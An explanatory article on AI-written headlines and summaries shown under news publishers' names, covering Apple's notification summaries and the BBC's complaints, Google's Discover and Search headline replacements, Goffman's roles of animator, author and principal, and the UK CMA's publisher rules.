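# AI rewrites shown under a publisher's name: attribution, disclosure and responsibility

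## How an AI rewrite comes to carry a publisher's name

An AI rewrite is a headline, summary or paraphrase that a language model produces from someone else's text. These rewrites became part of everyday phone and search use in 2024, when Apple introduced software that condenses notifications and Google began placing AI-written answers at the top of its results pages. A rewrite usually appears beside the name, logo or link of the publisher, the organisation that issued the original text. The operator, the company that runs the interface, decides what it shows.

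The technology site The Verge published an article about Microsoft's AI assistant under the headline "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible". Google's search results still linked to The Verge but showed the headline as "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". The *Columbia Journalism Review* described the case in *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), an article on search engine optimisation in newsrooms. Google told the magazine that a language model had generated the new headline from text on the article page, as part of a small experiment. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, noted that the article never used that phrasing. The rewrite replaced a joke about Microsoft's habits with a jibe at marketing departments. Readers who saw only the search result could not tell from the headline that nobody at The Verge had written it.

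### From the newsroom to the screen

An editor writes the headline, and the site publishes it with the article. Google's software then copies the page without changing the wording. The wording changes only at the next step, when the operator's software passes the copied text to a model, which produces a shorter version. The interface then shows that version in place of the headline.

The source credit stays on a search result when the title is rewritten because the two are separate parts. In its guide for site owners, Google distinguishes the title link (the clickable headline), the snippet (a line or two of description) and the attribution, which can include the site's name, its small icon and the address of the page. Google can change how it produces the title link's text without changing the name and icon, which still correctly identify where the link leads. Phone notifications work in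 much the same way. The icon of the app that sent an alert stays when software condenses the alert's text.

To get a summary from a language model, the operator supplies the article, or the alerts waiting on a phone, with an instruction to shorten them. The model continues that text with a summary, producing one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of existing writing that can shape the result, the text the operator supplies as input and the far larger body of text on which the developer trained the model. A summary can therefore contain a phrase or an assumption that is not in the article. The operator has to add a separate step to check the summary against the article.

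Apple (2024) described one such system, which summarised notifications using a model small enough to run on the phone, with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Apple added parameters tuned for summarising and trained them on summaries written by larger models, keeping only the better summaries. To test the system, Apple had graders rate 750 sampled responses for each kind of summary on five dimensions, and counted a response as good only if they rated it good on all five. Apple acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance".

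According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, current iPhones summarise long notifications and stacks of several notifications. A stack from a news app may hold alerts about unrelated stories, which the model compresses under a single icon. The phone's owner chooses which apps' notifications to summarise, and the guide's instructions include no role for the publisher in that choice.

AI Overviews, the answers at the top of Google's results pages, draw on many pages. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the system may run several related searches for one question and looks for more supporting pages while it generates the answer. The credit is a set of links, some of which Google may find after it has started writing.

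### Animator, author and principal

The terms for describing this arrangement predate language models. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), a collection that includes the essay "Footing", Erving Goffman argued that the everyday word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator is the "talking machine", the body that produces the sounds. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is "someone who is committed to what the words say". Goffman called these three roles together the production format of an utterance.

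In ordinary conversation, the same person chooses the words, says them and stands by them, so people rarely notice that these roles can be separated. Goffman gives examples in which different people fill them. A person who reads a deposition aloud speaks words that someone else chose and stands by. An interpreter may deliver, in another language, a speech that a speechwriter wrote and a politician stands by.

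In the Copilot case, the animator is Google's results page, which shows the line to the reader. The author is the model together with Google, which built the model into its product and gave it the task. The Verge appears to be the principal, because its name is where readers expect to see who is committed to the words. But The Verge had not committed to them, and its staff objected publicly when they found the change.

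Goffman's principal is a person acting in some social capacity, often as a member of a group that speaks as "we", so a news organisation fits the role easily. A model fits the role of author less well. Goffman's author chooses both what to express and how to word it, but in a rewrite different parties make those choices. The Verge's writer decided what to report about Copilot, while the model's output determined how much of it reached the reader and in what tone. A model also does not hold sentiments in any sense that Goffman had in mind. Calling the model and its operator the author is a convention for naming the party whose system produced the wording. Even then, more than one company may be involved, since Apple custom-built its current models in collaboration with Google.

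The same essay suggests why a reader would take the publisher for the principal. If somebody asks what a third person said and the answer is "Shut the window", the listener understands these as the third person's words because the context supplies the missing "she said". In the same way, a reader can take a sentence shown beside a news site's name as the site's words, even without a phrase such as "the site said".

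### Three questions inside the word "attribution"

For Google's guide, attribution is the part of a search result that identifies the site. Wührl and colleagues use the word for an acknowledgment that a model used a certain work in some way to produce its output, and they note that critics call the term overloaded even within their own field. Students of conversation attach a further sense to it. In *Interactive Footing* (2007), an analysis built on Goffman's terms, a woman called Ann tells a story in which she repeats a remark by her husband, Don. Ann voices the remark, and her telling holds Don accountable for having made it. Three questions are in play:

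- Who wrote the words?
- Where did the information come from?
- Who answers for errors?

A traditional newspaper gathers the information for an article, has a reporter write it, and prints any correction. For the Copilot headline, Google's model wrote the words and The Verge's article supplied the information, but people disagree about who is responsible for a mistake. The source credit shows only where the information came from.

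Better source credits would not settle the other two questions. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) criticises the usual credits in model-written summaries as coarse, because they point to whole documents or passages, and as late, because the system adds them after generating the text. Guan's method first breaks every source into single claims, each tied to an exact quotation, and then writes a summary in which every sentence ends with identifiers leading back to those quotations. On a collection of news articles, this raised the recall of attributions to multiple sources from 38% to 64% and cut the time people needed to verify a claim by a factor of 3.4. However, the wording is still the model's, and the quoted publishers have not approved it.

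Operators tend to leave it to readers to check for errors. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns that the answers "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place. Publishers fear that they will be blamed anyway. Jessie Willms, a co-founder of the newsletter *WTF Is SEO?*, told CJR that altered headlines are especially frustrating for journalists when people already have so many reasons to distrust news organisations.

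Xexéo (2026) reports in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that journals and scholarly societies broadly agree that an AI system cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility, and that the human authors are responsible for the final text. This rule works because a named person submits the manuscript and can read it first. A publisher cannot review its headline in the same way when the headline is changed on someone else's screen.

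### Four forms, and three older practices

Quotations, search snippets and journalists' paraphrases have long shown one party's material to another party's readers. In a quotation, the quoted person chose the words and is responsible for them, and the person quoting is responsible for copying them correctly.

Google's *Control your snippets in search results* explains that Google extracts snippets mainly from the page itself and sometimes from a short description in the page's code. A badly chosen passage can mislead, but the words already exist on the page or in its code. A publisher who objects can block snippets or limit their length with a tag.

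Google's ordinary search titles can differ from the title in a page's code. *Influencing your title links in search results* lists headings, other text on the page and the text of links from other sites among the material Google uses for them. If a page's code still has "2020 admissions criteria" while its visible heading has 2021, Google may show the later year, using words that somebody had already written.

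When journalists paraphrase another outlet, they choose new words and publish them under their own bylines. A phrase like "The Verge reports that" marks what Goffman calls a change of footing, from speaking for oneself to reporting someone else. If the paraphrase is wrong, the outlet that printed it is responsible for the correction.

AI text that carries a publisher's name takes four forms, which the table sets beside these practices.

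| Text | Who chose the words | Whose name appears | Whose position it seems to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The quoted person | The quoted person's, inside someone else's text | The quoted person's |
| Extracted snippet | Usually the publisher; the operator picks the passage | The publisher's | The publisher's |
| Journalist's paraphrase | The journalist | The journalist's, with the source named in the text | The source's, as the journalist reports it |
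| Replacement under the publisher's name | The model and its operator | The publisher's | The publisher's |
| Summary with links | The model and its operator | The operator's, with publishers as linked sources | Open to dispute |
| Invented article | The model and its operator | The publisher's | The publisher's |
| Publisher's own AI summary | The model, at the publisher's request | The publisher's | The publisher's |

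The Copilot headline is a replacement. So are the Apple notification summaries that the BBC complained about, and the line "US reverses foreign drone ban", which Google's news feed Discover attached to a PCMag article reporting the opposite. A replacement appears where an extracted title would, but its words may not appear anywhere in the source. It reads like a paraphrase but has no byline for whoever wrote it and no phrase such as "PCMag reports". A reader who suspects a mistake has to open the article to check.

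Of the four, a summary with links is closest to a journalist's paraphrase, because the answer appears in the operator's own part of the page and the publishers appear as sources. But a journalist normally reads a source before relying on it and can say which sentence rests on which source, whereas a link at the end of an AI-written paragraph may support all of it or a single clause. This problem is worse when sources disagree. In Guan's tests, the systems used for comparison resolved such conflicts without mentioning them, so the reader saw only one version of events. Wührl and colleagues point out that readers who feel they have the information they need may see no reason to visit the original, even with a link in view, and that news publishers regard the practice of summarizing their work this way as a kind of unsanctioned republishing.

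A model can invent a plausible story or reference that carries a real publisher's name. It looks like a rewrite, but no original exists, whereas quotations, snippets and paraphrases have a source even when they distort it. Scholars encountered this problem early, when models made up references. Xexéo cites work from 2023 that found fabricated citations in texts by OpenAI's ChatGPT, and an argument from the same year that such inventions can amount to falsifying the scholarly record. Xexéo adds that by 2026 almost all the references ChatGPT 5.4 gave were correct. When a model does invent an article or reference, readers have no original to compare it with, and the publisher has no article of its own to correct.

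A publisher's own AI summary, such as a few model-written lines above a story on a newspaper's site, brings the roles back together. The model still produces the wording, but the newspaper chose the tool, can edit the result and publishes it as its own. Like Goffman's politician with a speechwriter, the newspaper is committed to words it did not compose. The summary need not repeat any sentence from the story, as a quotation or an extracted snippet does, and it may reach readers before anyone at the paper has checked it, unlike a journalist's paraphrase. A note that AI helped to write the summary would not tell readers whether anyone had checked it. Xexéo calls such statements "often true but weak", because they leave out whether the author reviewed the output.

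## Apple's notification summaries and the BBC's complaint

Apple brought its notification summaries to the UK on 11 December 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. The Star's *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification* reported that within two days the BBC had complained about a false news alert that appeared on iPhones under its name. Apple later withdrew the summaries for news apps, redesigned them and brought them back, and they are still part of the iPhone in late 2026.

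### One line for several alerts

The summary of a stack of alerts is a single line at the top, with semicolons between the parts that come from different alerts. A user can tap the line to open the stack and read the original text of each alert, as 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* explains. Someone who only glances at the lock screen does not see the publisher's words.

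In the first version, a small symbol of an arrow with a few horizontal strokes was the only sign, beside the app's name and icon, that the text had been rewritten. The Apple blog Daring Fireball, in *Apple Claims It Will Soon ‘Further Clarify’ Which Notifications Are AI-Generated Summaries*, called the symbol clever but argued that most users do not know to look for it. A user who sees a claim from "BBC News" can reasonably presume that BBC News is reporting it. Even a user who worked out that the symbol meant the text was condensed would not know whether the BBC or Apple had condensed it.

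Each phone writes its own summary from the alerts waiting on it, so most people's summaries are probably unique, according to BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. Apple does not monitor what people see on their devices, for privacy reasons, and AppleInsider noted that this makes errors harder to fix. Neither the BBC nor Apple could therefore look up what had appeared under the BBC's name, so both relied on users to notice and report mistakes.

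### What the summaries changed

The summary that prompted the BBC's December complaint began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself; Syrian mother hopes Assad pays the price" and ended with a police raid on the office of South Korea's president. Mangione was the suspect in the killing of Brian Thompson, an American health insurance executive, and had not shot himself. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reported that the other two items were accurate. The BBC had not released the full text of its original alert when 9to5Mac covered the case, so the summary could not be compared with it exactly. Compared with the events themselves, the summary kept the suspect's name and a shooting but left out Thompson and made Mangione the victim.

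A similar error had appeared under the New York Times's name three weeks earlier, on 21 November. A summary of three of the newspaper's alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested", but the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at the investigative site ProPublica posted a screenshot of the summary. BBC News could not independently verify the screenshot, and the New York Times declined to comment.

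On Friday 3 January 2025, users of the BBC News app saw a notification summary reading "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a darts player, had won his semi-final the night before, and the final was still hours away. This time the BBC published a screenshot of the three original alerts, and BBC News traced the error to its story about the semi-final. The summary left out that the win was in the semi-final, so it wrongly reported that Littler had won the championship.

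That same Friday, a summary of alerts from the BBC Sport app correctly stated that Littler would face Michael van Gerwen in the final. iPhones were therefore showing two incompatible accounts of the darts under the BBC's name, and the BBC had written neither. The same summary continued, "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay." Nadal is Spanish, and the line appeared to come from a story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player, and the effect of his openness on the sport. The summary kept the nationality, sport and subject, but it substituted Nadal's name and turned a feature article into an announcement. Shortening alone cannot explain the wrong name. It may have come from another alert in the stack, or from the text on which Apple trained the model, where "tennis player" would appear with Nadal's name far more often than with Reis da Silva's.

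Vibe 107.6's *Apple suspends AI-generated news summaries after criticism over misleading notifications* lists Sky News and the Daily Telegraph among the other publishers affected. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a summary on the writer's own phone that called an anti-vaccine lawyer a "vaccine lawyer". In a 15 January post reproduced by TapSmart, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler complained that a summary of Washington Post alerts had got every fact wrong.

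A headline leaves out most of the article's detail, and a single word such as "warrant" or "semi-final" can decide whether it is true. Mantia (2025) argued in *AI Summaries* that Apple should simply show three headlines, each cut off where the space runs out. This could also mislead readers, since a headline about a win in a "World Championship semi-final" would become false if the phone cut it off just before "semi-final". But every word left on the screen would be the publisher's own, and the reader could see that the headline was incomplete.

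### "Published in our name"

The BBC objected to the use of its name as well as to the factual errors. A spokesperson said that audiences must be able to trust "any information or journalism published in our name and that includes notifications". In Goffman's terms, the summaries made the BBC appear to be the principal of statements it had never made. After the Littler and Nadal errors, the BBC called on Apple to fix the problem urgently because such mistakes had happened several times.

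The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) went further and asked Apple to remove the feature. Vincent Berthier, who heads its technology and journalism desk, called false information under a news outlet's name "a blow to the outlet's credibility" and a danger to the public's right to reliable information. RSF also said that generative AI was "too immature" to produce reliable information for the public and that nobody should be allowed to market it for such uses. 9to5Mac found this statement vague because it could mean Apple's summaries alone or all generative AI. Britain's National Union of Journalists also wanted Apple to remove the summaries.

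Daring Fireball dismissed the calls for removal as "hysterical nonsense". It found the summaries useful and rarely wrong, and wanted Apple to make it "crystal clear" which alerts were summaries and which were verbatim. The post also considered letting publishers opt out, which Apple did not allow, but an opt-out would miss headlines that arrive through an email app or a news aggregator. It argued that notifications belong to the people who receive them, much as the sender of an email cannot opt out of the recipient's inbox filter. That comparison is limited, because a filter sorts emails without rewriting them. A user may well be entitled to a summary of the BBC's alerts without Apple presenting the wording as the BBC's.

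Apple declined to comment in December and first replied publicly on Monday 6 January, more than three weeks after the complaint. In the statement, quoted in Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*, Apple said its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, were "in beta" and that it was using feedback from users to improve them. It said an update in the coming weeks would "further clarify when the text being displayed is summarization provided by Apple Intelligence", and it encouraged users to report unexpected summaries. Apple also told the BBC that the summaries were optional, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*.

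The promised update would clarify who wrote the summaries but would not make them more accurate. Daring Fireball asked for both changes. Six Colors (2025) did not accept beta status as an excuse, because Apple had put the features into finished software and advertised them heavily as a reason to buy its newest phones. It added that a label would not stop the feature from too often turning information into misinformation. Apple had known that errors were likely. AppleInsider recalled that Tim Cook, then its chief executive, had said in June 2024 that the results might fall "short of 100%", and that Apple's built-in instructions to its models included the sentence "Do not hallucinate."

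### From an arrow to a label

Ten days after promising a clarification, Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system. Apple called the change temporary. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that other types of apps kept the feature. For BBC alerts, this was the most complete fix to the attribution problem, because the lock screen again showed only what the BBC had sent. The change did not affect headlines that arrived by email.

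The same update changed the summaries that remained. Apple set them in italics and warned that they might contain mistakes, as The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reported. Users could also turn off summaries for a single app from the lock screen. The italics distinguished summaries from ordinary alerts only for people who knew what the italics meant, and they did not show who wrote the text. The warning covered only errors, and the new switch gave users more control but no information about the text.

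Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in the fourth test version of iOS 26 and released them to everyone in September. After the update, users chose on a set-up screen which kinds of apps to summarise. News and entertainment was the only category with a warning, according to AppleInsider. It read, in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." This is more specific than a general notice about mistakes, because it implies that the summary will differ from the publisher's headline. But it appears when a user chooses the setting, perhaps months before a false summary arrives, and it leaves the checking to the user.

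Apple also added two notices to the alerts themselves. The first time the phone summarised a news app's alerts, it showed a prompt with buttons to continue summarising that app's notifications or turn the feature off. 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* found that this prompt disappeared for good once the user pressed either button. The second notice, a line reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", was permanent.

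Of all the changes, this label identifies the author most directly. It names Apple's system beside the summary, so readers do not need to know what a symbol or typeface means. Unlike the red warning, it does not mention errors. The word "summarized" can suggest a faithful condensation of what the BBC reported, and the BBC's name and icon still appear beside the text. Readers learn from the label that Apple's software chose the words, but not that the BBC had no chance to approve them. In the test version, Apple added the label only for news apps, so a summary of a newspaper's newsletter in an email app would have had the italics without the explanation.

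Apple changed little of this in 2026. iOS 27 came out on 14 September. Its full release notes, reproduced in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, list no change to news summaries, and Apple's guide still lists them as an option. Lane wrote in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart* (July 2026) that the italics and the label were the only signs that the phone had altered a news alert, and that senders still could not opt out. Lane writes for Courier, which sells notification software, and advises its customers to put the main point first and make each alert understandable on its own. A publisher that follows this advice edits its alerts partly for Apple's model, but still cannot see the summaries the model produces.

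### Errors and readers

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for Apple's news summaries, before or after the suspension. In January 2025, MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* noted that Apple had not disclosed how many reports users had sent in. When the feature returned that July, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* again found strange news summaries. A month after the public release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* had found no reports of new controversies. Its writer had noticed about one wrong summary a week across all his apps under iOS 18 and could recall none since the return. This is one person's memory, and a false summary is easy to miss unless the reader opens the originals. For 2026, Lane cites Apple's own tests, in which people preferred the new on-device model to its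 predecessor more than twice as often as the reverse, though this doesn't show how many summaries were false.

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested Apple's on-device model for bias in its summaries. In 200 generated news stories, the summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if the character was White, 64% if Black, and over 80% if Hispanic or Asian. In 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a Google model one third the size. Of the Apple model's invented associations, 72% followed stereotypes.

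The Nadal summary resembles these invented associations because it attached a story to the wrong person. However, the percentages do not apply to news summaries on the lock screen. As AppleInsider pointed out, the researchers used developer tools and wrote their texts to be vague about race and gender, whereas a news alert usually names the person it is about.

AI Forensics studied the model's output, not how readers respond to it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether iPhone users notice the label, or whether the label leads them to blame Apple rather than the BBC for a false line. The survey figures on blame are about a different product, AI assistants that answer questions about the news.

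## Google's AI-written headlines in Discover and Search

Less than three months after Apple brought news summaries back to the iPhone, The Verge found that Google was putting AI-written headlines on publishers' stories in Discover. This personalised news feed opens when users swipe right on the home screen of a Samsung Galaxy or Google Pixel phone. Google picks the stories in Discover, whereas publishers choose which alerts to send to a phone. Discover readers decide whether to open a story largely from its headline.

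### From experiment to feature

On 2 December 2025, Sean Hollister, a senior editor at The Verge, reported that Google was experimentally replacing publishers' headlines in Discover with AI-written ones of about four words (Hollister, 2025, *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense*). Some were accurate but dull, such as "Origami model wins prize" for a story about a 14-year-old whose folded paper can hold 10,000 times its own weight. Others were false. A Google spokesperson called the change "a small UI [user interface] experiment for a subset of Discover users" and said the new design altered "the placement of existing headlines". But Hollister had seen headlines that the publishers had not written, such as "Steam Machine price revealed" on an Ars Technica story.

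Google then seemed to back away from the AI headlines. *Google’s AI news bot is still confused*, a follow-up post at The Verge, reported that Google was no longer replacing the site's headlines, although Discover had linked a summary of one of Hollister's scoops to an unrelated IGN article. On 23 January 2026, however, Google told Hollister that the AI headlines were now a feature, one that "performs well for user satisfaction". The statement, printed in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (Hollister, 2026), included no figures, and Google declined an interview. User satisfaction would be a poor measure of accuracy anyway, since a reader who believes a false headline has no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

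By January the AI headlines were longer, and Discover showed more of the publishers' own headlines alongside them. Hollister had also received some AI headlines as push notifications, which opened a chat with Gemini, Google's AI assistant, instead of an article.

### What the replacements changed

The table sets five of Google's headlines beside the publishers' own words, shortened where they are long. PCMag's words come from the article's text.

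| Publisher and subject | Publisher's words | Google's headline | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica, on a games console | "Valve's Steam Machine … don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | Lost qualification |
| PC Gamer, on a video game | "Baldur's Gate 3 players discover how to build an army of unkillable kids …" | "BG3 players exploit children" | Changed tone |
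| 9to5Google, on wireless charging | "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds …" | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | Lost qualification |
| Wccftech, on graphics cards | "Radeon RX 9070 XT Outsells … On Popular German Retailer" | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | Lost qualification |
| PCMag, on US drone rules | "a headline saying that the drone ban was dropped. Is that true? No." | "US reverses foreign drone ban" | Reversed meaning |

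Ars Technica had told readers what price not to expect, because Valve, the console's maker, would not announce the price until the following year. The model dropped that warning and added the word "revealed", so "lost qualification" understates the error.

PC Gamer's original headline was a joke about a trick in a game. Google's four-word AI version reduced the game's name to its initials, so it reads like an accusation about real children. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) gives the original in full. In *Google’s toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours*, PC Gamer asked readers not to blame its writer.

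The Qi2 headline turned advice about one kind of charger into a fault of the whole charging standard, and some readers may have thought the phones themselves ran slower. Wccftech's story was about one week's sales at one German shop, but the headline "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" could just as easily mean that AMD's card was faster.

The drone headline most clearly reversed the meaning of its article. PCMag had explained that the US Commerce Department dropped its proposed restrictions only because action by the Federal Communications Commission had made them redundant. Jim Fisher, who wrote the article, told Hollister that the headline "makes me feel icky". Discover also gave The Verge's story about its awards for the CES technology show the headline "Robots & AI Take CES", which Hollister considered close to the opposite of the story's conclusion.

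The four-word limit explains some of these errors, since it left no room for a phrase such as "at one German retailer". But Discover continued to show false headlines after Google relaxed the limit. On 26 December it showed "Steam Machine price & HDMI details emerge", although no such details had emerged, and in January it showed a headline about the arrival of a handheld console that had been on sale since 2024.

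The examples come from journalists who depend on Google for readers, and The Verge's parent company, Vox Media, is suing Google over its advertising technology. Anyone can still check the individual errors against the articles. But reporters collect the worst cases, so the examples cannot show what share of Discover's headlines is wrong.

Google's AI-written headlines fell short of the standards it sets for publishers. Its Discover guidelines reject clickbait, as The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* pointed out. PC Gamer explained that sites risk a lower ranking if a headline says a release date has been "revealed" when the article doesn't give one. Google now also tells sites to fact-check AI-written text by hand before publishing it, including the titles, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*.

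### The notice behind "See more"

In the early test, Discover showed the notice "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" only to readers who tapped "See more". Those who just scrolled through the feed saw a headline beside a publisher's name. Android Authority found no visible AI label, and nothing to show that the wording was Google's rather than the publisher's.

Readers who did tap learned that a model had generated something, but not whether it was the headline, a summary or the article. That sentence of the notice also didn't name Google, so a reader who saw it near PC Gamer's name might conclude that the magazine was using AI to write its stories. Apple's label avoids this confusion by naming Apple's own system. Google could have used "Headline written by Google", which is about as long as the headlines themselves.

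The timing was also a weakness. A headline affects people who never tap anything, and they are the most likely to leave with a false belief. Where the EU AI Act requires a notice, it must be clearly visible by the time people first encounter the content.

### Topic headlines and single stories

Google denies that it rewrites headlines in Discover. In its January statement, it said each AI headline belongs to an overview of a "trending topic" covered by several sites. Google told Hollister that such an "overview headline" draws on many sites' coverage and does not replace any one article's headline.

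Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) accepted that the distinction is technically correct and described how the cards work. Up to three icons appear at the top, with text such as "Android Authority +11". Tapping the headline opens an AI-written summary, and tapping "+11" opens a list of articles under their original headlines. However, the large picture comes from the first outlet named, and tapping it opens that outlet's article. The card also lacks the Follow button that appears on a single outlet's story.

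The list of articles supports Google's account, but a reader has to open it to find that none of the twelve outlets used the headline on the card. Before then, the only clues are a number and a missing button. CJR noted that the cards often link to just one story. On such a card, readers see one outlet's name and picture under what looks like that outlet's headline, rather than the range of sites the headline supposedly reflects.

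Google's account may explain the drone error. PCMag warned in its article that misleading headlines on other reports could make people think the government had changed course. A model that combined coverage from several sites could have taken the false reversal from those reports, which Discover then attached to the article that corrected them. Even if Google is right about how it produced the headline, PCMag would still appear to announce something it had denied.

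Other headlines did not match the topic of the linked article. A card headed "Glasses-free 3D tech wows" was about technology from a company called Leia, but it linked to a TechRadar story about another company, Visual Semiconductor. Hollister suspected that Google had confused the TechRadar story with one from CNET.

Hollister compares Google to a bookshop that replaces the covers of the books on display. If Google's description is right, the headline is written for a group of articles, so it is closer to a sign for a whole table of books. Customers would have no trouble with that sign on the table, but Google puts the headline on a single article, as if the shop had attached the sign to one book.

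Google calls the line its own overview headline, so it has more or less accepted the role of author in Goffman's sense, the party that chooses the words. But the card still makes the first outlet look like the principal, the party whose position the words express. A Munich court has since had to decide whose statement an AI Overview is.

### The test in Search

On 20 March 2026, The Verge's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines* reported that Google had begun changing headlines in ordinary search results too. Besides the Copilot headline, it found that Google had shortened "I used the 'cheat on everything' AI tool and it didn't help me …" to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". The short version contains no false statement but leaves out the verdict, and Hollister thought it sounded almost like an endorsement of a product that The Verge does not recommend. Google did not tell readers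 in the results that it had replaced the headline.

A search result links to one page under one site's name, so Google could not say that these titles described a topic. It said instead that it wanted titles that better matched what people had searched for, on all kinds of websites. Google confirmed that the test used generative AI but said that a launched version would not, without explaining how that version would produce new titles. It also reminded The Verge that it had adjusted search titles for years. Hollister replied that Google used to shorten a long headline or choose between two that the publisher had supplied. Hollister had never seen Google write its own headline in 15 years of editing technology news.

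The test seems to have been limited. *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (heise online, 2026) describes a search from Germany on 22 March that returned two of the affected articles under their original headlines. In April Google told CJR that it had no plans to roll out the feature but would run similar experiments. Publishers have reason to be cautious about that assurance, because Discover's AI headlines went from "small experiment" to feature in less than two months.

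Google's plans for Discover now go beyond headlines. In *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (2026), Southern reported that job listings in October 2026 described teams that would generate and recommend AI content for the feed. *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (2026), also by Southern, describes an internal roadmap for a feed that could catch people up on events even when nobody has written about them. In those cases, the AI text would not misstate a publisher's headline, because no article would exist.

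### What publishers asked regulators for

Regulators have dealt with these headlines only indirectly, through a wider dispute over Google's use of news articles in its AI products. CJR reported that a US judge dismissed an antitrust suit by two small publishers in March 2026. The publishers alleged that Google had monopoly power over search and had become "America's largest news publisher". The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in 2025 over concerns that publishers could not keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, which gives longer AI answers. In June 2026 it was still examining Google's conduct, including the use of YouTube videos to train AI, according to *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS.

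The UK has gone furthest toward regulating how Google uses publishers' content. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose binding rules on it. The CMA began consulting on rules for publishers' content in January 2026, five days after The Verge reported that the Discover headlines would stay. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, argued that its members cannot refuse Google's crawler, the software that copies web pages, because they need to appear in search results. Google also uses those pages in its AI products.

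Publishers got much of the control they wanted. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 3 June 2026, requires Google to let them withhold individual pages or sections of a site from its AI features. Google may not push them down the ordinary search results for doing so. Google had objected that page-level control would mean constantly re-crawling pages and would confuse users, but the CMA found no evidence that it would need more crawling. The CMA also added a control over fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. But it refused to require separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, reasoning in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that too many controls could make the choice harder. Some publishers had wanted Google to ask for permission first, but the system Google has built includes every site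 by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

They got less on attribution. Many asked for "prominent" credits or a minimum standard. The final rule requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach it, while allowing for user experience and "design aesthetics". A few wanted a formal process for correcting wrong attributions. The CMA considered this too onerous because Google could have to act on complaints from a material fraction of the several billion websites in its index. It also dropped the idea of making Google publish accuracy figures, partly because no other company would have had to do so.

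Google must instead publish explanations. In its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA asks Google to describe how it chooses which sources to credit, how it monitors those credits and what it does about factual errors. Google must also tell publishers how to flag a wrong or missing credit, according to the CMA's short August guide, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

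The CMA's rules do not give publishers the right to have their own headlines shown. Attribution under the rules means crediting a source and linking to it, and Google does not have to tell readers that a model wrote the headline. The accuracy requirement might still help in a case like PCMag's, since a card that says an outlet reported the opposite of what it did is hard to call accurate.

A publisher that objects to an AI headline can therefore do little except withdraw. In June Google began testing a switch that removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and "AI Overviews in Discover", according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Google calls its trending topics "AI-powered" overviews, so the switch probably covers them. However, the switch also removes the site's links, so the site gets no traffic from these features. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting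 Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* cites tracking data showing Google's Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews on American news searches, so a site that opts out could also lose its place in Top Stories. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to extend the controls worldwide.

Most of the UK rules took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide the page-level control. That control would let PCMag withdraw a single article from the AI features and keep the rest of its site in them, but a false headline on a news story may do most of its damage before anyone at the publisher sees it. It is less clear whether the rules would also cover rewritten titles in ordinary search results. The CMA expects the controls to apply to services that produce "a substantial amount of generative output" in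 response to searches, and a five-word title may not count as substantial.

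## AI assistants that cite news brands, and whom readers blame for errors

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions about the news in their own words and name publishers in both the text and links. An assistant can write "according to PCMag" before a claim PCMag never reported, whereas a Discover card only shows PCMag's name near Google's headline.

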